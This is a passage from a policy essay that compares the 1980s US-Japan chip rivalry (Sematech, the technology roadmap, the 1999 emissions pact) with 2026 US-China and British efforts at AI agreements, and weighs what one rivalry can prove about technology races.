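Some officials in Washington still worried that taxpayer-funded knowledge would leak abroad. Sematech responded by requiring foreign members to get written permission before using unpublished data from the subsidised years. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, writes that the Pentagon actively encouraged opening Sematech to foreign members, and that the industry's earlier recovery was critical to winning political support for the change. Flamm helped devise the policy as an official, so he has reason to defend it, but he credits the recovery rather than his own persuasion.

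In 2005 Panasonic became the first Japanese company to join a Sematech programme, followed by NEC, which Sematech had turned away in 1988. Both joined a subsidiary that did not share Sematech's most advanced research, such as its work on lithography, so some suspicion lasted more than a decade after Japan had lost the lead.

### A national roadmap becomes international

American chipmakers published their first official National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors in 1994. It set out when they expected to make finer circuits over the next 15 years, what tools and materials they would need, and which missing pieces could delay them all.

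A shared schedule helps because chipmaking tools and materials depend on one another. A company that builds a machine for printing finer lines cannot sell it until another company has a photoresist that can record those lines and a third has a tool that can inspect them. If each waits for the others, all three are late. With a common date, each can invest expecting the others to be ready.

Sematech wanted to cut the time between generations of manufacturing technology from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap still used a three-year cycle, but the next generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition used a two-year cycle. The industry associations of the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan then jointly took over the roadmap. Regulators might normally object to competitors coordinating the timing of new technology, but the 1984 antitrust law gave research consortia some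 protection.

Computer buyers probably gained the most. Flamm's figures show quality-adjusted DRAM prices falling by about 8 percent a year between 1991 and 1995 and by 53 percent a year between 1995 and 1999. The roadmap cannot explain all of the decline, because memory makers had also built too many factories and were competing hard.

Some companies later asked to slow the schedule because each new generation cost so much to develop, but nothing came of it. Flamm explains that a firm could not risk slowing down while its rivals might carry on and beat it to market. The chipmakers had cooperated closely with their rivals to speed up development but found no way to cooperate on slowing it. This limits what the roadmap can show about safety, because precautions usually take time.

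### The 1999 agreement on perfluorocompounds

One of the council's projects did limit what companies could do. In April 1999 its members promised to cut their emissions of perfluorocompounds to at least 10 percent below a baseline by the end of 2010. The promise was voluntary, and most members used 1995 as the baseline.

Chipmakers use perfluorocompounds, gases that contain fluorine, to etch circuit patterns into wafers and to clean deposits off the walls of their machines. Inside the machine, a plasma, or electrically charged gas, breaks the compounds apart and frees the fluorine atoms that do the etching and cleaning. Any gas that does not break apart escapes into the air unless the plant destroys it. These gases are very stable. Carbon tetrafluoride, one of the most common, lasts about 50,000 years in the atmosphere, and a kilogram of it warms the planet thousands of times as much as a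 kilogram of carbon dioxide.

Companies mostly estimated their emissions instead of measuring them at the chimney. EPA's *Semiconductor Industry* puts the share of gas that escapes at 10 to 80 percent, depending on the gas and the equipment, though engineers had once assumed that the machines used up most of it. A hypothetical plant might use 1,000 kilograms of a gas with 10,000 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. If 60 percent escapes, the plant releases 600 kilograms, equivalent to 6,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If 30 percent escapes, the release is equivalent to 3,000 tonnes.

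Such errors cancel out in a percentage target if a company uses the same wrong share for 1995 and 2010. They do not cancel out if the company switched to another gas in between, because the two estimates then have different errors.

South Korea and Taiwan got later baselines because, according to EPA, their companies used negligible amounts of these gases in 1995. South Korea's baseline was 1997, and Taiwan's was the average of 1997 and 1999. If a country's emissions had risen from 5 units in 1995 to 50 in 1997, a 10 percent cut would have meant getting down to 4.5 units with a 1995 baseline but only 45 with a 1997 one. A growing industry would have been unlikely to accept the 1995 baseline. Still, "negligible" is surprising, since Samsung was already the world's fifth-largest maker of integrated circuits in 1995. The later baselines were also valuable to companies that were expanding fast.

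In 2011 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, announced that council members had cut emissions by 32 percent, more than three times the target, while producing far more chips. Its *Global Semiconductor Industry Exceeds Goal to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2011) reports a 31 percent cut for American companies. These are the industry's own figures.

### How much the agreement achieved

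Cheaper methods probably account for a good part of the cut. Companies adjusted their machines to use less gas and switched to nitrogen trifluoride for cleaning, which also has a strong warming effect but can break apart almost completely in the machine. If the plant in the example switched to 1,000 kilograms of a gas 17,000 times as strong as carbon dioxide, and only 2 percent escaped, its emissions would fall from 6,000 tonnes to 340. Each kilogram would also do more cleaning. American companies had been working with the EPA to find such methods since 1996, three years before the agreement.

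The size of the cut also suggests that not every reduction was expensive. Otherwise, companies would have stopped soon after reaching 10 percent. Nobody was suing them over these gases, as workers and neighbours had over solvents, so they had little other reason to go further.

But some companies also installed devices that destroy leftover gas before it reaches the chimney. These cost money and make no chips, so a company would be unlikely to buy them without an outside reason. The agreement may also have made the cheap methods available sooner. Bartos and colleagues, who studied the target for the EPA, note that the industry wrote the target into the international roadmap and expected it to create a market for cleaner tools. Toolmakers could then develop these tools knowing that nearly all their large customers had made the same promise.

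The best test of the agreement would compare members with chipmakers that had not promised to limit emissions, but the comparison would be unfair because those firms were often newer and growing faster. Bartos and colleagues expected companies outside the council to have almost 20 percent of the world's capacity by 2005, mostly in China, Malaysia and Singapore. Some production, and its emissions, had therefore moved outside the agreement. China's association joined the council in 2006 or 2007.

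The agreement probably led companies to adopt cheap methods sooner and to adopt a few costly ones they would otherwise have skipped, but nobody has separated the two effects. The council's next target, for 2020, was easier to meet. It called for a 30 percent cut in emissions relative to output, so total emissions could rise by 40 percent if production doubled.

### Which conditions mattered

Four conditions may have made the emissions agreement possible. Members had a quantifiable target, meeting it cost them little, their governments were on friendly terms, and American firms had already regained the lead. Because all four held at once, this agreement alone is not enough to determine which were necessary, but the other cases help.

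Motorola and Texas Instruments worked with Japanese firms while the United States was losing ground, so companies did not need a secure American lead to cooperate. But official approval came only after the recovery, when Sematech admitted foreign firms. Even then it excluded firms from Japan, a close ally, so friendly relations between governments were not enough. Cost seems to have mattered most in whether companies accepted limits, since the same companies that agreed to cut emissions would not agree to slow the industry's technology roadmap.

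### Talks between the United States and China in 2026

China is not an American ally, and officials in both countries describe AI as a contest. Even so, Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first American president to do so in nine years, and the two governments promised a relationship of "strategic stability". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) presents the meeting as a welcome, more pragmatic approach to AI, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the promise of the new consultation channels as uncertain. In a sign of tension, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims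 to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

The talks became more specific when Xi visited Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Negotiators had discussed AI that month during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The World Semiconductor Council had also grown out of a trade dispute. But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His statement is some of the most direct support from either rivalry for the claim that the pursuit of primacy crowds out safety.

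At Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but that phrase alone does not commit either country to anything specific.

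Bessent said that the military promise had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why the two leaders could make it. Chipmakers could likewise limit gases that did not affect who sold the most chips. In the same interview, he said that American AI companies had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened its limits on AI chips that week.

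The promise is hard to check. Bessent spoke of "major" military operations without saying which ones count. If an officer approved a hundred targets in ten minutes on a computer's advice, with six seconds for each, a government could say that a human was involved, but the officer would have made few real decisions. The promise is easy to keep today, but keeping it would become harder if weapons began to act faster than people could follow.

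The incident channel is more practical and does not require friendly governments. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, during the Cold War. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue that the two countries need to talk regularly before anything goes wrong.

Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The 300-millimetre consortia could compare tests without giving away their products, but their results did not match up because they had tested in different ways. An American and a Chinese laboratory could likewise get different results for the same model if only one let it use software tools, so they would need to agree on the method first.

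In a 2026 Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("China-US AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), Abiri proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Governments could check such duties more easily than a general promise of human involvement. But these duties would also take up companies' time, which chipmakers were unwilling to give up even among friends. Any numerical limit would also require agreement on a baseline. If the two governments capped computing power at today's levels, China would have as much reason to object as South Korea had to a 1995 baseline.

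### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. In a speech on 30 November 2026, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

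This is a change for Britain, which, like the United States, refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration in February 2025. Burnham has suggested that international principles should come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). With that order, Britain could agree to principles before knowing what its companies can deliver. The American chipmakers knew what they could deliver when they signed the emissions agreement, because they had already worked with their own regulator for three years.

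| Agreement | Measurable target | Low cost | Friendly governments | Secure American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip emissions, 1999 | Yes, from estimates | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | No | Yes, mainly talks | No | Ahead, but not by much |
| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | No, "major" is undefined | Yes, for now | No | Ahead, but not by much |
| Manchester Compact, proposed | Not yet | Yes for principles, less so for independent checks | Not across the whole G20 | Ahead, but not by much |

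Low cost is the only condition that clearly holds in all three AI cases, and that is because the promises are still vague. Britain may do best to start with incident disclosure. Countries could define an incident, count the reports and compare them, and reporting a failure need not delay a company's next model. They would have to watch for work moving to countries outside the agreement, a problem Bartos and colleagues found in chips. The G20 has an advantage there because it includes both the United States and China.

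## How the AI race differs from the chip rivalry

In July 1986 Japan gave in to most of Washington's demands on chips, less than fourteen months after American chipmakers filed their complaint. Japan relied on American troops for its defense and on American customers to buy much of what it made. Washington has no such leverage over China. AI also differs from chips in how much harm an accident could do, who funds the technology and how fast it changes. Some of these differences make the four claims about technology races more likely to hold for AI, and others less likely.

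### An ally and a military rival

Paul Nadeau points out in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war* that America's military rival in the 1980s was the Soviet Union. The worst military danger that serious observers saw in Japanese chips was that the Pentagon would come to depend on them. By contrast, Schoff and Ito (2019) explain in *Competing With China on Technology and Innovation* that China's leaders have since 2012 prioritized "military-civil fusion", the transfer of commercial technology to the armed forces.

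Japan's need for protection also limited how hard it could push back, as the Beijing researcher Zhang Monan argued in the South China Morning Post's *Lessons from an old trade war*. Reagan's 1987 tariffs covered $300 million of Japanese goods. By the end of 2019, Bown reports, the United States and China had tariffs on more than $450 billion of each other's goods, over half of their trade. China did not put tariffs on American integrated circuits and chipmaking machines, presumably because it needed them. When Washington restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, the company bought chips from Taiwan and South Korea instead. American officials then had to threaten to cut those suppliers off from American machines and software.

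This difference strengthens the claim that pursuing primacy crowds out cooperation. The joint factories and the emissions agreement during the chip rivalry were deals among friendly countries, so they are weak evidence about rivals who may one day fight. The difference also weakens the claim that a country in decline deregulates, at least for exports. Congress punished Toshiba over sales to the Soviet Union, and officials now have the same kind of security reason to restrict what American companies sell to the economic rival itself.

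Fear of a military rival is also harder to check against evidence. Market research firms published Japan's chip sales every year, so anyone could see when the American share stopped falling, but nobody publishes comparable figures on how well the Chinese army uses AI. Fear of China may be better founded than fear of Japan was, but a mistaken estimate could go uncorrected for longer.

### Accidents that cross borders

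Any harm from the solvent that leaked from Fairchild's tank was limited to people in south San Jose. A failure of advanced AI could hurt both the United States and China, for example if a system escaped its developers' control or helped a terrorist make a pathogen. The two governments therefore have a reason to care about each other's precautions, which Washington and Tokyo never had with chemical tanks. This weakens the claim that the pursuit of primacy crowds out safety, because a country that won by skipping its tests could itself be harmed.

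The chip plants harmed their workers and neighbours, whereas an AI disaster could also ruin the winner of the race. This difference only slightly weakens the claim that racing leads rivals to cut precautions, because teams still cut them in the race model that Armstrong and colleagues built. People harmed by the chip plants could also act against them. Workers and neighbours sued the chipmakers, and a fire chief threatened to close their plants. An American harmed by a Chinese model would struggle to sue its developer, and no official has authority in both countries. Outside pressure did more than anything else to clean up the chip plants, but it will probably do less about the worst AI risks.

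Many AI failures will still be local. If a bank's software wrongly refuses loans in Ohio, the borrowers can sue there, and the history of the chip plants is a reasonable guide to what happens next.

### Who pays

Sematech's members and the Pentagon put about $1.7 billion into the consortium over nine years, roughly half each. In the first six months of 2026, the United States imported $143.2 billion of processing units, mostly for private data centres. That is 84 times Sematech's nine-year budget, or about 35 times after inflation. The Genesis Mission's early awards of $320 million equal about ten hours of those imports.

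A government that fears decline can add little to sums this large. This weakens the claim that perceived decline leads to industrial policy, if industrial policy means subsidies for AI developers. Washington can more easily loosen rules through measures such as tariff exemptions, quick approval of data centres and relief from state laws, so the claim about deregulation is stronger for AI than for chips. Subsidies still matter for chip factories, where private investors hold back. METI estimated in 2021 that one advanced plant cost between 500 billion and 1 trillion yen, or about $4.5 billion to $9 billion.

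Private funding also removes one way for governments to protect the public. Congress could reserve $10 million of Sematech's budget for cleaner chipmaking because it was paying half the costs. Privately funded AI companies need not accept such conditions, so a government that wants precautions has to pass a law or make them a condition of its own purchases.

### Months instead of years

Seven generations of DRAM reached the market between 1974 and 1992. In the AI race, DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after OpenAI first showed a version of o1.

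AI advances faster than memory chips did, but governments have not sped up. Fujitsu announced its bid for Fairchild in October 1986, and Congress gave the president power to block such takeovers 22 months later, in August 1988, well within the three-year life of a DRAM generation. The Commerce Department's rule on renting AI chips abroad also came 22 months after the release of DeepSeek's R1, about seven times as long as a rival three months behind could have needed to catch up.

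The short cycle strengthens the argument for deregulation, because a rule that takes six months to satisfy does more harm when the lead is only three months. Its effect on the claim about fear is mixed. Officials are more likely to act on out-of-date measurements, as the Commerce Department did when it set price floors from old cost figures. But false alarms should also end sooner. Engineers could test R1 within hours, whereas it took ten years to see that Japan's Fifth Generation computers were a disappointment. Even so, a law passed during a brief scare could stay in force long afterwards.

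Chip factories take years to build, so AI hardware changes more slowly than AI models. The 1980s rivalry is therefore a better guide to policy on chips and data centres than to policy on models.

### The Chinese reading

China's government presents the chip rivalry as a warning. According to its statement in China Daily's *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), the United States forced Japan to sign the 1986 agreement by opening a trade investigation and imposing tariffs, after which Japanese firms' market share fell from 50 percent to 10 percent. In April 2023, days after Tokyo announced limits on exports of chipmaking equipment, China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, told his Japanese counterpart that Washington was now "repeating its old tricks against China", according to DW's *Japan and China's foreign ministers discuss disputes* (2023).

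The government's statement has the order of events wrong. Reagan imposed the tariffs in April 1987, nine months after Japan signed the agreement, to punish Japan for not keeping it. The South China Morning Post article contains a similar mistake, since it dates the tariffs to 1985. In both versions, the tariffs appear to have forced Japan to sign.

The two percentages are right, but the statement leaves out the dates. METI gives Japan's share as 50.3 percent in 1988 and 10.0 percent in 2019. Japan's share peaked two years after the agreement was signed, and most of the next 31 years came after it expired in 1996. While the price floors were in force, Japanese firms made large profits on memory chips. The best evidence for the Chinese reading is that the floors did not apply to South Korean firms, so they gained customers. But the agreement only sped up a challenge that Samsung had already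 begun.

Washington has repeated some of its tactics against Japan in its dealings with China, as predicted. American officials used Section 301 against both countries, and Caixin Global's *China Has to Learn From Past U.S. Trade War With Japan* (2018) described the tactics as the same. But Reagan's officials wanted Japan to charge more for its chips and buy more American ones, while the Biden and Trump administrations have refused to let China buy the best chips. The 1986 restrictions applied to the prices of Japan's own exports, and American toolmakers counted Japanese factories among their best customers. The state-run Global Times nevertheless claimed that Japan had faced export restrictions "similar to today's", in an article that Asia Times disputed point by point. American policy toward China is therefore more severe than the comparison with Japan suggests.

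Not all Chinese writers describe Japan as a victim. Feng (2019), in *Japan's chip development history relevant for China*, recalls that American technology helped Japanese firms make more than 100 million transistors a year by 1960. In Sinification's *Why China is winning the chip war*, He Pengyu attributes Japan's rise to the low-power CMOS technology that American firms had neglected. On that reading, China should look for openings that the leader has overlooked. China is already expanding in older types of chip, and forecasters expect it to have 39 percent of world capacity for them by 2027.

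The claim about fear also applies to Beijing, since even an inaccurate history can influence policy. In *The lesson from Japan*, Feng (2023) urged China's government, research institutes and companies to work together to defeat an American "chip war". Chinese observers described Washington's 2018 ban on sales to the telecoms company ZTE as a wake-up call, but China had set up its national chip fund in 2014. METI estimated that by 2021 China's national and local chip funds came to more than 10 trillion yen, or about $90 billion. American pressure probably strengthened an industrial policy that China had already begun.

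### The Japanese reading

Japanese accounts also blame Washington, but they spread the blame more widely. Tsugio Makimoto, a veteran of the Japanese chip industry, wrote the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Rise and Fall of Japanese Semiconductors*, which first appeared as articles between 2006 and 2008. The table compares his explanation with those of the two governments and of Hutcheson, an American analyst who followed the industry from the 1970s.

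| Account | Causes of Japan's decline |
|---|---|
| Chinese government, 2023 | American trade pressure; American government support for American firms |
| METI, 2021 | Trade friction and missing the move from memory to processors; failure to separate chip design from manufacturing; weak digital demand at home; low investment while neighbours subsidised their firms; insistence on all-Japanese research |
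| Makimoto, 2006–08 | Relative decline of the home market; the move from memory to processors; lack of joint projects with government; slowness to use specialist manufacturers; chip divisions trapped inside large electronics companies; slow response to global markets; weak links with universities |
| Hutcheson, 2012 | Arrogance after success; missing the source of demand; the wrong manufacturing strategy; finance and exchange rates; competitors' strategies |

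METI lists trade friction first, while the American list omits it. METI has an obvious reason to blame foreigners for a decline that happened while it was in charge, but it also criticises its own approach to research. In *Racing for the New Rice*, Duchâtel (2021) reads METI's analysis as giving more weight to missed changes in technology and business than to the agreement. In *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry*, Akabane (2026) gives the agreement more weight, but also describes how Japanese firms kept doing everything themselves after Taiwan's TSMC had shown that a company could specialise in manufacturing.

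Makimoto describes an American influence that Beijing's statement omits. Americans had attacked the VLSI project as unfair collusion between government and industry, and he says Japan then ran no comparable chip project from 1980 to 1995, a period known as the "15 years in blank". Negrine and colleagues suggest another reason for the gap. Once Japanese firms could compete without the government's help, they resisted its influence, and joint research stopped. The loss was probably modest, since the earlier subsidies had been small compared with the firms' sales.

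Japan's later behaviour supports the claim that perceived decline leads to industrial policy. METI's 2021 strategy extrapolated Japan's falling market share to almost zero, much as a 1987 American government projection had shown the American share falling well into the 1990s. Officials also feared that American subsidies aimed at China would destroy what remained of Japan's industry (Kelly, 2021, *Japan sees peril in U.S. chip hub to counter China*, Reuters). Japan has since subsidised a TSMC factory in Kumamoto and Rapidus, a new company aiming to make the most advanced chips by 2027. Akabane doubts that Rapidus will make Japan more secure, because almost no Japanese industry uses such chips and most customers will probably be American.

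### The American reading

Many Americans now think the alarm over Japan was overdone. *'Japan Inc.' and Other Tales of Industrial Policy Apocalypse*, by Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, collects examples of that alarm. In 1985 the New York Times Magazine ran an essay by Theodore White that treated Japanese exports almost as a continuation of the Second World War. Two years later, members of Congress smashed Japanese electronics with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In 1988 Clyde Prestowitz, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that no Americans were competing in high-definition television. But by 1994 Japan had abandoned its analogue standard because the digital one that American developers favoured was going to win.

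Thierer also cites a 2007 study by the economist Marcus Noland, who found that most of Japan's industrial support had gone to large, politically influential industries that were already backward. A research institute at Japan's own Finance Ministry concluded in 2000 that the Japanese model had caused the country's failure. Any American fear of Japan's planners was therefore largely misplaced.

This reading relies on hindsight, since few people in 1988 could have known that the Tokyo stock market would crash two years later. All but two American merchant DRAM producers had also left the business, so some of the losses were real. Thierer picks the most embarrassing predictions, and a collection of the decade's calmer forecasts would look different. He also considers China a far more serious threat than Japan was, so even he does not treat the mistaken predictions about Japan as proof that current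 fears about China are wrong.

Nadeau credits American innovation and Japan's crash, not the trade agreements, with restoring the American position, which fits the evidence on the recovery. But he goes too far in writing that the United States avoided industrial policy during the rivalry, since Washington negotiated price floors and a market-share target and spent $848 million on Sematech. A critic can fairly say that these measures achieved little.

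### What one rivalry can prove

Nobody can rerun the 1980s without Japan to see what the rivalry caused, and three other developments could each have produced some of its apparent effects. Reagan was already cutting regulation when alarm about Japan began, the Cold War ended while Sematech was spending its federal money, and Tokyo's stock market crashed shortly before American firms regained the lead.

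An example with invented probabilities shows how much this matters. Suppose a historian thinks it equally likely that perceived decline does or does not cause deregulation. If it does, a looser antitrust law had a 90 percent chance of passing in 1984. If it does not, the law still had a 60 percent chance because of Reagan's programme. The law's passage should then raise the historian's belief only from 50 percent to 60 percent. Suppose the historian also starts at 50 percent on the claim that perceived decline causes industrial policy. If that claim is true, the administration had a 90 percent chance of funding something like Sematech. If it is false, the chance was perhaps 20 percent, because the administration disliked subsidies. The funding of Sematech should then raise the historian's belief to about 82 percent.

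The same reasoning weakens the evidence on cooperation. Sematech admitted foreign firms after the United States had regained the lead, but by then the Soviet Union had also collapsed and Japan's economy had stalled. Any of these three changes could have made Washington more relaxed about foreign participation.

Comparisons within the rivalry help to separate some causes. For example, American chipmakers faced the same Japanese competitors but differed in chemical safety. Japan itself started research consortia in 1996 and subsidised factories after 2021, when its firms were losing ground and Reagan had long been out of office. The claim about industrial policy is therefore the best supported of the four. But all these examples come from one industry, and most involve the same few countries.

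### What Sputnik would add

The American response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 would be a useful second case because the rival was a hostile nuclear power. President Eisenhower disliked large spending programmes and tried to calm the public, but in 1958 the government created NASA and the agency that became DARPA, and Congress funded science education. Eisenhower had no general programme of deregulation like Reagan's, so if officials relaxed safety rules for rockets or nuclear tests, a historian could link this to the race with more confidence.

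The nuclear arms race would also be a test of the claims about fear and cooperation. American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by 1961 satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain all stopped testing nuclear weapons from late 1958 until 1961, and in 1963 they signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union thus accepted limits on a dangerous technology at the height of their military rivalry. The chip rivalry could not have provided such an example, because the United States and Japan were allies.

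Governments paid for almost all of the early space race, and neither side was selling satellites to the public. A historian could therefore learn little from Sputnik about a race that private companies pay for, and would need a third case, such as the rush to build railways in the nineteenth century.
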